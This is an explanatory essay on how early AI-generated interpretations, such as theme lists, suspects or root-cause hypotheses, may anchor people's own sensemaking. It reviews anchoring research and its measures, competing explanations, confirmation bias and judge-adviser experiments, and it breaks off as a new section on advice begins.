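# Anchoring on early AI interpretations in individual and group sensemaking

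## What is anchoring on an early AI interpretation?

Anchoring is people's tendency to make judgements closer to a number or idea they have just encountered than they otherwise would, even when they have no reason to trust it. Psychologists have studied the effect for about fifty years, mostly by showing people a number, asking for an estimate, and measuring how far the estimate moves towards the number. An AI assistant can show people an interpretation of some material before they have formed their own. An interpretation is an account of what the material means, such as a set of themes, a suspect, a diagnosis or a summary. If the early AI interpretation draws a user's own account towards it, the user has anchored on it.

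Suppose three researchers have interviewed twenty nurses about why they left their hospital. One of them uploads the transcripts to an AI assistant, mainly to keep them in one place, and a minute later it lists five themes: workload, pay, rigid shifts, poor equipment and too little training. All three researchers see the list before reading any of the transcripts. Some weeks later they publish their findings, with workload first. Workload might have come first without the list, but the researchers can't tell from their findings, because no second team read the same transcripts without seeing it. An anchoring experiment mainly adds that second team.

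### How people make sense of a pile of material

Researchers call the team's work sensemaking, which is gathering scattered information and building an account of what it means, usually in repeated rounds. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) gave an early definition of it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer a particular question. For the nurses, the representation is the set of themes, and encoding means deciding which passage belongs under which theme. Searching matters as much as encoding because people replace a representation when it works poorly.

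Later writers most often borrow Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's model, which grew out of studies of intelligence analysts. Pirolli (2006) describes its two loops in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*. In the foraging loop, people seek information, filter it, read it and extract what looks useful. In the sensemaking loop, they build a mental model and revise it until it fits the evidence as well as they can make it. Each loop feeds the other, and people work both bottom-up, from data to theory, and top-down, from theory to data. For example, a researcher working bottom-up reads six transcripts and notices that several nurses mention a manager who ignored complaints. Working top-down, she then rereads the transcripts for distrust of managers and finds two nurses who liked their manager but left anyway, so she renames or splits the theme.

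*How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) lists the stages of the sensemaking model in order: search and filter, read and extract, schematise (arrange the extracts into a structure), build a case, and tell the story. An AI's list of themes puts the team at the schematising stage before anyone has read or extracted anything. The team can still work backwards from the themes to the transcripts, as is normal in the model, but they will be reading with a theory that none of them came up with.

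How much that matters depends partly on which account of sensemaking one accepts. Guan and Rieh (2026) compare several in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*. In the account by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, a frame determines which data count as relevant, and the data in turn reshape the frame. If that is right, a borrowed frame influences people before they have agreed with it, because it affects which passages they think are worth marking. Karl Weick, who wrote about organisations, held that people act first and then construct the meaning of what they did.

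The risk of settling on an interpretation too soon predates AI assistants. Pirolli's project sought to reduce confirmation bias in the sensemaking loop, which in that case was analysts' habit of favouring evidence for their own existing beliefs.

### What current assistants show first

NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with collections of documents, behaves much like the assistant in the nurses' case. According to Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM*, once a user adds sources, the chat panel shows a generated summary of them all. The program sometimes also makes an unrequested report, slide deck or audio overview, and it can label and sort five or more sources by topic. Google's *8 expert tips for getting started with NotebookLM* recommends that users who don't know what to ask start with the software's suggested questions, which guide them through the material "until you think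 of something you want to ask". The software can therefore also set the order in which users explore the material.

Social scientists who analyse interviews often use a program called ATLAS.ti to attach labels, called codes, to passages of text. Its AI Coding feature splits documents into segments, generates codes for them and groups similar codes into categories. ATLAS.ti recommends the feature for "initial theme discovery", and any coding the researcher has already done by hand does not affect the output. In a second version, the researcher first enters a research question or hypothesis. The company tells users to treat the results as a starting point and review them critically. This is sensible advice, but it also puts users in the situation that anchoring research studies, where people start from a suggested answer and then revise it.

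In software operations, an AI may interpret a problem before an engineer looks at it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a monitoring service with an AI agent that looks for the cause when a system misbehaves. AWS's *Now in GA* (2025) explains that customers can set an alarm to start an investigation automatically. An engineer who opens the investigation may therefore find that it already contains hypotheses about the root cause. AWS's *View and continue an open investigation* says that the engineer accepts or discards each suggestion, and that accepted suggestions join the findings and help direct the rest of the investigation. Accepting a wrong suggestion early could therefore skew much of the investigation.

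Not every product works in this order. Cortico, which makes tools for analysing recorded conversations, has its AI suggest tags from a codebook that the team has written itself, so people choose the frame before the software applies it. Advice to researchers tends to divide the work differently. SJSU iSchool's *Using AI to Assist Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026) recommends using AI to summarise transcripts, suggest codes and group similar excerpts, while leaving interpretation to people. That division seems hard to maintain, since grouping excerpts is already a large part of interpreting them. Cho and colleagues suggest that the more a system selects and reshapes the raw material, the less work remains for users and the more they rely on it to determine what is important. Guan and Rieh make a similar point about literature reviews. Someone who would once have grouped the papers, compared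 their methods and revised the grouping now receives a finished synthesis and only has to check whether it looks plausible.

All these pages describe what a product can display or what somebody recommends. A user can close the summary and start reading, and the product pages give no figures on how many do.

### The claim that AI will usually speak first

Cheng and Houben (2026) state the worry most directly in *Who's Sense is This?*, a three-page paper for a workshop at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Both researchers are at Eindhoven University of Technology. The paper presents an argument and reports no experiment.

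Cheng and Houben start from the view that understanding normally stays vague for much of the process. An assistant helps because a user can type a few scattered sentences and get something useful back. The problem, in their view, is that the assistant resolves the vagueness as it answers, by restating the material, filling gaps, and offering hypotheses that nobody on the team proposed. Goyal and Fussell's earlier study of people working together led Cheng and Houben to expect that an insight presented too soon can fix attention on one aspect before anyone has checked the insight's quality. They think the same could happen with machines, and that AI "will usually be the one that presents insight prematurely". They give no count to support "usually", but the guess seems safe in the nurses' case, because software can list themes in a minute and a colleague needs a week to read the transcripts.

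They illustrate the stakes with two tasks. In crime analysis, an AI might link clues by assumption where the chain of evidence has a hole in it, then present the result as a diagram with confident captions. In travel planning little hangs on the answer for society, but the traveller's preferences matter more than any objective standard, and a hotel brand that sponsors the AI company might turn up more often than it deserves. From there they raise three questions:

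- Will early AI insights affect, dilute or even exclude people's own perspectives, and with what consequences?
- What happens to later consensus and decisions if the insight that people adopted is misleading, or if it is logically correct but the matter turns on preference?
- How could designers ease these problems through the interaction, the interface and the AI's behaviour?

A list of themes from the nurses' transcripts is wrong if it includes a theme that no nurse raised. But several different lists could all be right, and the choice among them depends on what the researchers want to know.

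Cheng and Houben suggest three reasons why people might adopt the AI's view. The first is algorithm appreciation, the tendency in some settings to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The second is over-reliance. Based on research on AI-assisted design, they think that good early results make people view the system favourably, and that its speed tempts people to accept its output. The third is implicit persuasion. People respond to computers partly as social actors, and a fluent, personal manner or a well-drawn diagram may sway them independently of the content.

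These three reasons are reasonable guesses, but they mostly explain why someone would follow an AI at any time. Only over-reliance has much to do with timing, and there what matters is whether the system succeeds early on, not whether the user has already formed a view. A list of themes would still be fast, fluent and algorithmic if the team saw it after reading everything. Explaining why *early* should be worse than *late* requires a further reason, and anchoring, which is not among the three, is the obvious candidate.

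### Anchor, advice and deference

An anchor is a value or idea that someone meets before making a judgement and that draws the judgement towards it, even if the person doesn't endorse it. Ines, one of the three researchers, thinks the AI's list is generic and decides to ignore it. She reads all twenty transcripts, but passages about workload catch her eye, and when a nurse complains about a ward manager who never answered messages, she files that under workload too. Her own list ends up closer to the AI's than it would have been if she hadn't seen it. Psychologists disagree about whether this happens because people start from the anchor and adjust too little, or because the anchor brings matching evidence to mind.

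Advice is an opinion that the receiver treats as evidence. Marek has read six transcripts and knows that the software processed all twenty. He compares its themes with the six transcripts, drops the theme of poor equipment, keeps workload, and gives the list some weight because it draws on more transcripts than he has read. His account also moves towards the AI's, but he could explain why.

Ruth copies the five themes into the draft and looks for a quotation to go under each. She is deferring, which means accepting another's judgement in place of making her own. Deference isn't always foolish, and most people defer to a laboratory about their blood count. But it differs from anchoring, because Ruth hasn't formed her own interpretation of the transcripts for the list to influence.

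The three might hand in identical pages, but they would respond differently to new information about the list. If the team learns that the assistant processed the wrong folder, Marek stops counting the list as evidence and goes back to his six transcripts. Ruth has to start again. Ines changes nothing because she doesn't think she used the list, so her reading stays skewed. Suppose instead that the files were right but the list missed distrust of managers, which the nurses hint at but seldom name. Ruth's draft will miss it too, unless she happens to notice it while looking for quotations. Marek and Ines each have some chance of catching it. Real people will mix these ways of working, sometimes within an afternoon.

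### Two ways to measure the pull

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a seemingly random number, which gave participants no apparent reason to treat it as advice. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Some later experiments with visibly random devices, such as a die, found no anchoring, so it remains possible that people partly treat even a wheel's number as a hint.

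The anchoring index turns such a result into a single figure. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed it:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman wanted to choose anchors fairly across different questions, so they first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Their average index was 0.49.

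The size of the anchoring effect varies a good deal with the question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes a version of the African-countries question with no wheel and with anchors of 12 and 65. It reports mean estimates of 26.36 and 48.22, which give an index of about 0.41 (using means, whereas the original formula uses medians). The same people also estimated the height of the tallest redwood after anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet, and those estimates give an index of 0.74.

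A high index does not necessarily mean that people reasoned badly. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran their experiment inside a mobile prediction game where players could unlock hints. When predicting the length of a flight, for example, players could see its longest or shortest recent duration. The average index was 0.61. But most of the hints were true and relevant, as they acknowledge, so some of the movement toward the hints was presumably just good use of information.

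Research on advice uses a different measure, the weight of advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who studied pathologists working with an AI, give the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marek has finished the transcripts and estimates that 8 of the 20 nurses blame workload. The assistant's count is 16, and he revises his to 10. His weight of advice is (10 − 8) ÷ (16 − 8) = 0.25, meaning he moved a quarter of the way toward the assistant's count. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. The value is negative if someone moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if they overshoot it, and is undefined if the advice equals their first estimate. Many researchers change negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size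 of the effect.

The two formulas are closer relatives than they look. Suppose that a person's answer is a weighted average of their own opinion and the number they saw, with a weight *w* on the number:

answer = (1 − *w*) × own opinion + *w* × number seen

If the person wrote down their own opinion first, rearranging gives the weight of advice. If not, the researcher can show a high number to one group and a low number to another. Provided the groups are alike, subtracting the low group's answer from the high group's cancels out their own opinions and leaves the anchoring index. So the index, unlike the weight of advice, works for people who saw the number before they had an opinion. Marek has a weight-of-advice score, but Ines, whose case is the one that matters for early interpretations, can't have one because she saw the AI's list before she had read a page.

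Neither figure alone shows whether someone gave the advice too much or too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. By that standard, Marek moved too little. If the advice comes from a random wheel, any weight above 0 is too much. A weight of exactly 1 might belong to Ruth, or to someone who checked every transcript and found the machine's count correct.

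A more basic difficulty is that "Why did the nurses leave?" has no scale, whereas "How many nurses blame workload?" has one from 0 to 20. Tversky and Kahneman tied adjustment from an anchor chiefly to numerical prediction. Psychologists have since found anchoring without numerals, in judgements of length, weight and volume, but those are still quantities, and themes are not. If the AI lists five themes and Ines lists four, one can count how many they share, but only after somebody decides whether "workload" and "too few staff" are the same theme. No point lies halfway between pay and distrust of managers, so there is no distance to divide by. An experimenter could still give two teams different lists and see whether their accounts differ in the direction of what they saw. That would reveal a pull, but not whether the teams had gone a third of the way towards the AI's account or the whole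 way, which is much of the difference between adjusting from an interpretation and deferring to it.

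## Why do anchors pull judgements towards them?

Whether a list of themes can act as an anchor depends on why anchors work. People may adjust too little from the anchor, think of evidence that matches it, change how they use the answer scale, or stop near the anchor because that is a sensible way to save effort. Under all four explanations, an ordinary numerical question produces an estimate too close to the anchor. To tell the explanations apart, experimenters have to change something else, such as how hard people think, how long they have, or what they judge after seeing the anchor.

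### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, called insufficient adjustment, is that people move away from the anchor but stop too soon. To illustrate this, they gave students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and the other saw the same numbers in reverse. The students didn't have time to finish, so they had to multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The median answer was 512 for the ascending sequence and 2,250 for the descending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their partial results.

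The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process step by step. A person asks whether the value they have in mind is plausible. If it isn't, they shift it a little and ask again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. For example, most people asked for the freezing point of vodka think of 0°C, know that vodka freezes below that, and work downwards. Someone who would accept anything between −10°C and −30°C will stop at about −10°C, because they reach that end of the range first.

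People come up with the 0°C in this example themselves. Epley and Gilovich at first thought that adjustment explained only the effect of such self-generated anchors. When their participants described how they had reached an answer, they mentioned adjusting from their own anchors but not from the experimenter's. Nodding while answering presumably made participants readier to accept a value, and those who nodded stayed closer to a self-generated anchor than those who shook their heads. Later experiments seemed to confirm that adjusting takes effort. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (Frech, Häusser and colleagues, 2022) summarises one finding that people with depleted mental resources moved less far from the anchor.

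If adjusting takes effort, paying people for accuracy should make them adjust more. It did so for self-generated anchors but usually not for supplied ones, and many researchers concluded that people don't adjust from supplied anchors at all. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) argued instead that people often don't know which way to adjust from a supplied anchor. When people estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from 0°C, an anchor they generate themselves, they know the answer is lower. With a supplied number, they often can't tell whether the answer is higher or lower. After moving one way, they may suspect that they have gone too far and move back, so extra effort doesn't reliably take them further from the anchor. When Simmons and colleagues made the direction clear, payment moved estimates further away, even from supplied anchors. Someone given an AI's list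 of themes usually doesn't know in what way the list is wrong, so they face the same difficulty.

People may also stop early because a large correction feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports experiments in which the last digit of participants' own mobile phone numbers determined what would seem extreme. In most, the digit set the largest adjustment participants could make. They were less willing to make a given adjustment when it was close to that limit, although they could see that the limit was arbitrary.

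The simplest version of insufficient adjustment has trouble accounting for time. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) expressed this version as a formula in which the total adjustment equals the size of each jump multiplied by the number of jumps so far, until the person stops. People in a hurry should therefore make fewer jumps and end up closer to the anchor. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants.

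Across four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were about half or twice the true length. Some of them had only two minutes for 30 rivers. Estimates after high hints exceeded those after low hints by 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, and the difference between these two gaps was well within chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the rest, but the anchors influenced both groups about equally.

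In one of the other two studies, participants marked their answers on a visual scale and overshot the true value, so high anchors led to *lower* estimates. In the other, participants chose between two possible answers and the anchors had no detectable effect, although with only 60 participants a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Anchoring may therefore depend more than researchers had assumed on asking people to type a number, so the findings may not extend to themes.

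Röseler and colleagues concluded that people don't adjust steadily in one direction, but they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation. They now favour a version in which people go back and forth. The time-pressure results are compatible with this, but also with hurried people simply jumping faster. Frech and colleagues' own experiment is harder to reconcile with adjustment. They telephoned half of their 104 participants between 2.30 and 4.00 in the morning and had them answer anchoring questions immediately. The woken participants were sleepier and reported less mental effort than the daytime group, but their answers were no closer to the anchors, whether these were supplied or self-generated.

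### Bringing matching evidence to mind

Adjustment also doesn't easily explain the effect of anchors that are already plausible. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked people to value a house listed at $74,900, after giving them prices between $65,900 and $83,900. Any of these prices could have been right, so a person who stops at the first plausible value would have had no reason to adjust. Yet the prices still influenced the valuations. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) used this result to argue for a different explanation, selective accessibility.

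Suppose people are asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. To answer, they consider whether it might *be* 3,000 miles long and think of facts that would fit, such as its course from the north of the United States to the south. If the anchor is 200 miles, they need only think of the length of Louisiana. When they then estimate the river's length, those facts come to mind most easily. On this view, the anchor affects the estimate mainly through the evidence people gathered while considering it.

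Strack and Mussweiler tested this by changing what people judged after seeing the anchor. They asked 32 students whether a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate, was taller or shorter than a high or a low figure (150 or 25 metres for the gate). Some students then estimated its height and others its width. If the number alone caused anchoring, it should have influenced both estimates. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same, but only 0.24 apart when it changed.

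In a second experiment, students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with either −20°C or −50°C. Those given −20°C then gave higher estimates of the Antarctic temperature. But when the second question was about Hawaii instead, those given −20°C gave lower estimates, presumably because a milder Antarctic made Hawaii seem less warm by contrast. In a third experiment, people took longer to compare something with a plausible anchor than with an absurd one, but were then quicker to give their own estimate (about 4.4 seconds against 6.6, converted from the reported logarithms). That makes sense if comparing it with a plausible anchor had already brought useful facts to mind.

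These experiments are ingenious, but two of them had only eight people in each condition, and the third included a result that fits the explanation poorly. People can answer whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after 140, without recalling anything about his life, so neither question should bring much useful evidence to mind. Yet absurd anchors like these influenced estimates at least as much as plausible ones did. The average guess for Gandhi was 50 after the low anchor and 67 after the high one. Strack and Mussweiler acknowledged that a different process might explain this result and called for more research.

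Later evidence for selective accessibility is weaker. If the theory is right, considering an anchor should make knowledge that fits it easier to bring to mind. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, and a fifth using another method. None of the five found this effect. Röseler and colleagues regard the explanation as falsified. Some evidence does support the theory. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reasoned that an anchor should make no difference if it brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway, and they found that anchoring did disappear in that case. But Bahník later published a test that failed to show that anchors activate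 matching examples.

Selective accessibility also led to the best-known remedy, considering the opposite. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to mechanics and dealers, mentioned a high or a low price, and asked for a valuation. They asked some of the experts for reasons against the price, and the price affected those experts' valuations less. This result fits the idea that the price had brought one-sided evidence to mind. But reasons why a price is too high also indicate which way to adjust, and Simmons and colleagues identified uncertainty about direction as the main obstacle to adjustment. The remedy's success therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

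### Changing the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor may change the number people choose to describe an object without changing how they see the object itself. In one of their experiments, people who had first estimated a wolf's weight in pounds gave a lower estimate for a giraffe's. They suggested that after someone has thought about an animal of perhaps 100 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot, so a smaller number is enough to express "very heavy". They call this scale distortion. In support, they found that the effect did not carry over when the second judgement used a different scale.

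If scale distortion explains anchoring, an anchor that distorts people's sense of a metre should influence every estimate in metres. Strack and Mussweiler's students estimated both the heights and widths of landmarks in metres, yet an anchor for one dimension had little effect on estimates of the other. In the Hawaii experiment, both temperatures were in degrees Celsius, but the anchor pushed estimates in the opposite direction to the one scale distortion predicts. These experiments were small, so they count against scale distortion without ruling it out.

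Scale distortion would make early AI interpretations less worrying, because the anchor would change the answers people give without changing what they believe.

### Stopping early to save effort

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues accept that people adjust too little but question whether this is a mistake. More thinking makes an estimate more accurate, but it also takes time, and each further step usually gains less than the one before. At some point the next step isn't worth taking. In a simple form of their model, a person chooses the number of steps, *n*, that makes this total as small as possible:

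total cost = (cost per unit of error × distance still to go) + (cost per step × *n*)

Suppose the AI reports that 16 of the 20 nurses blame workload, and that a thorough reading would bring Ines to 8. She starts at the AI's figure, and each round of checking halves her remaining distance from 8. She loses 1 point for each nurse her answer is off by and 1.5 points for each round. She would lose 8 points with no checking, 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 with one round, 2 + 3 = 5 with two, and 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 with three. So she should stop after two rounds and answer 10, which is still too close to the AI's figure. If she lost 3 points for each round, she should stop after one and answer 12. If she lost 2 points for each nurse of error and still 1.5 for each round, she should do three rounds and answer 9.

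(In the full model, each step is a small random change that people are more likely to keep if it makes the estimate more plausible. The steady halving is a simplification.)

The model explains why an intelligent, well-meaning person might still end up too close to the anchor. It implies that people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high relative to the penalty for error. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested this with a task in which they controlled what participants knew and varied the two penalties separately. Participants adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. This held for both supplied and self-generated anchors. Lieder and colleagues concluded that the bias may be a sign that people are using limited time and mental resources rationally.

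Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that it's hard to know whether it measured anchoring. Their own null results don't refute the model outright, because a deadline is different from a penalty for each extra second. Still, people under a two-minute limit surely had less time for each river, so one would expect the results to show some effect.

### How well has the effect held up?

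Researchers disagree about what causes anchoring, but the basic effect is among the best established in psychology, at least for numbers that people have explicitly considered. The first Many Labs project repeated a set of published experiments with 36 groups of participants. It included four anchoring questions based on Jacowitz and Kahneman's work, and all four replicated, with larger effects than the original.

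Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by about 0.83 standard deviations on average. This is a large effect for psychology, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect varied widely between studies. About 94 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* is more cautious, reporting that well-powered replications support the direction of the effect but often find it smaller than early studies did.

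Anchoring also occurs with more realistic material than questions about rivers and redwoods. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) reviewed 29 studies of numerical decisions in law, with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor shifted people's judgements towards it by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none, though there were some signs of publication bias.

The evidence is much weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but never compare with anything. In a 2008 experiment, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich found that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concluded that such results are unreliable, and David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 after new experiments and a meta-analysis. Schley and Weingarten found reduced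 or absent effects for incidental numbers, random numbers, and anchors on a different dimension from the judgement. So the pull seems to require that people think about the anchor and see it as relevant to the question. If the user reads an AI's list of themes, the list meets both conditions far better than a restaurant's name does.

A meta-analysis can only compare studies that differed in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports an experiment with 1,968 people that varied several of these conditions deliberately:

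- Anchoring was stronger when people had another mental task to do at the same time, and when the anchor was more extreme.
- It was weaker when the experimenters tried to counteract the bias, when the anchor was less informative, and when people felt they knew more about the subject.
- Payment for accuracy and information about direction had small effects or none.

The pattern fits adjustment better than selective accessibility, and it also fits the idea that anchors matter more when people's own estimates are noisy. But each explanation has some evidence against it. The result for mental load suggests that thinking matters, whereas the results for sleepiness and time pressure suggest that it doesn't matter much. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, compares the experiment with the meta-analysis. Payment seemed to reduce anchoring across past studies but not in the new experiment.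 This difference fits less well with the resource-rational model, in which people should check more when errors have worse consequences. It fits better with the account of Simmons and colleagues, who expected payment to help only when people know which direction to adjust.

Current measurements aren't good enough to show which people are most easily anchored, according to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, which draws on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. Someone who is strongly anchored on one question may not be on the next, so a claim that experts or sceptics resist anchors needs better evidence than a correlation with a few test items.

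### When the anchor is a theme or a suspect

Suppose detectives give an AI a case file, and it names the victim's business partner as the likeliest culprit. There is no halfway point between two suspects, just as there is none between two themes, so insufficient adjustment in its original form does not apply. The detectives could adjust a related quantity, such as the probability that the partner did it, and researchers could measure that adjustment. But lowering the probability from 80 to 60 per cent might not change the investigation.

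A looser version of the explanation still applies. In Epley and Gilovich's loop, people test an answer, change it and test it again. The loop doesn't strictly need numbers, and Röseler and colleagues suggest that it could describe confirmation bias too. A researcher can revise an AI's five themes in the same way, by renaming one, merging two, checking the list against the transcripts, and stopping when it seems acceptable. Since many lists would be acceptable, the one she reaches will probably resemble the one she started with. Reluctance to make extreme changes could have a similar effect, because throwing out four of the five themes feels drastic even if all four are poor.

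The resource-rational model also carries over, because it depends more on weighing time against error than on having a numerical scale. Reading another transcript takes an hour, and a researcher who already has a plausible list may doubt that the hour will change much. The better she expects the list to be, the sooner she should stop. But the formula doesn't carry over, because detectives' error about a suspect may not shrink by half with each witness statement. They can be entirely wrong until they read the one statement that clears him.

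Scale distortion doesn't carry over to interpretations, except perhaps in words of degree. If an AI describes staffing on one ward as "catastrophic", readers might use "serious" more sparingly for the other wards. Scale distortion wouldn't make them suspect the partner, though.

Selective accessibility needs the least change to explain anchoring on interpretations. Detectives considering whether the partner committed the crime think of facts that would fit, such as that he owed money, had a key and had quarrelled with the victim. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the detectives decide whom to investigate. Strack and Mussweiler themselves compared the anchoring question to a test of the hypothesis that the anchor is the right answer.

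Selective accessibility is the explanation that transfers most easily to themes and suspects, but it has the poorest record on numbers. I don't think this refutes the prediction, because selective accessibility contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that people examine a hypothesis by looking for evidence that would fit it. Another is that this evidence then stays unusually easy to recall. Harris and colleagues' failed replications count against the claim about recall. Detectives with a case file don't have to rely on recall, so the statements they open and the passages they mark matter more. The best evidence about these choices comes from research on confirmation bias.

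### How anchoring differs from confirmation bias

Nickerson (1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or "a hypothesis in hand". The last of these matters most for early AI interpretations, because people can have a hypothesis in hand without believing it or caring whether it is true.

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is the standard example. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and, though they had nothing to gain from that guess being right, tested it with sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them each time that the set followed his rule, but these sets also fit a much broader rule, such as "numbers increasing in size". Only a set that broke their guessed rule, such as 3, 5, 7,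 could have shown them that the guess was too narrow.

Nickerson describes the related error of asking how well evidence fits one hypothesis but not how well it fits the others. Suppose that 80 per cent of nurses who leave because of workload mention exhaustion. A researcher with "workload" on her list will probably count each mention as evidence for workload. But if 80 per cent of nurses who leave because of a hostile manager also mention exhaustion, the ratio between the two is 1, and the mentions don't help her decide between the explanations. She can't notice this if a hostile manager isn't among the themes she is considering.

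Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that many separately named biases are a prior belief combined with a tendency to process information in ways that fit it. They cite evidence that this tendency affects what people notice, search for, accept and remember, even when they have no stake in the answer or are trying to be impartial. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people initially believe whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, with effort. If he is right, people who read and understand the AI's list will initially believe it.

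Anchoring on an interpretation differs from confirmation bias in how it should affect a user who dislikes the AI's answer. People who think a hypothesis is false may look for evidence against it, which Nickerson points out is still confirmation bias because it favours their existing belief. Ines thought the AI's list was generic. If confirmation bias dominates, she should look for what the list missed and end up further from it than if she had never seen it. Anchoring, if it is the stronger effect, should leave her closer to the list despite her doubts. Researchers could test which effect dominates by asking people what they think of an interpretation before they start reading, then comparing the sceptics' accounts with those of people who saw no interpretation.

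Both ideas assume that people do some work on the material themselves. In *Information Uptake*, Schweickart (2015) questions whether averages can show that they do. In his experiments, people estimated the populations of countries, saw figures for some of them, and estimated again. They sometimes adopted the figure outright, sometimes rejected it, and sometimes blended it with their own estimate. If half of a group copies a figure and half ignores it, the average moves halfway even though nobody moved halfway. Schweickart also found that people misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the figure only if they had used it, which suggests that the influence was more deliberate than most explanations of anchoring assume. A study of AI interpretations that reports only an average could therefore suggest that people adjusted partway, like Ines, when some had adopted the AI's interpretation,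 like Ruth, and others had rejected it.

### Predictions for early AI interpretations

The table applies the explanations to a user who sees an AI's interpretation of some documents. "Pull" means how much closer the user's account ends up to the AI's than if the user had not seen it. Several entries are extrapolations from research on numerical judgements. The table omits scale distortion because it makes no clear prediction about themes or suspects.

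| Condition | Insufficient adjustment | Resource-rational stopping | Selective accessibility, as biased search |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort | Less pull, mainly if users can tell how the AI is wrong | Less pull if errors have become more costly | Little change, or more pull if users spend the effort on finding support |
| Time pressure | More pull | More pull, because checking costs more | No clear increase, since users also have less time to gather support |
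| A warning that the AI may be wrong | Little change unless it shows what to correct | Less pull if users expect checking to pay off | Little change unless users look for contrary evidence |
| A more trusted source | More pull if users accept its answer as plausible sooner | More pull, because checking seems less worthwhile | Little change, provided users consider the interpretation either way |
| User interprets first | Less pull, because users start from their own account | Less pull if they have already done the costly reading | Less pull from the AI, but users may now favour evidence for their own account |

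## What changes when people see someone else's judgement before forming their own?

Most explanations of anchoring predict that an interpretation will influence people less if they have already formed their own. Psychologists have tested this with human advisers for about thirty years by varying whether people answer a question before or after seeing someone else's answer. Some of their results conflict. In one set of experiments, seeing advice first made people more confident in it, while in another it made them less confident. In a third, the most accurate people were those who couldn't form an opinion of their own.

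### The judge-adviser experiment

Suppose Marek has to report how many of the twenty nurses blame workload, and a colleague who has also read the transcripts tells him her count. The report will carry his name, so he decides what to do with her number. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced an experiment to study this arrangement. As Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they felt that psychologists had neglected it, because research on groups mostly looked at equal partners deciding together and research on individuals left other people out.

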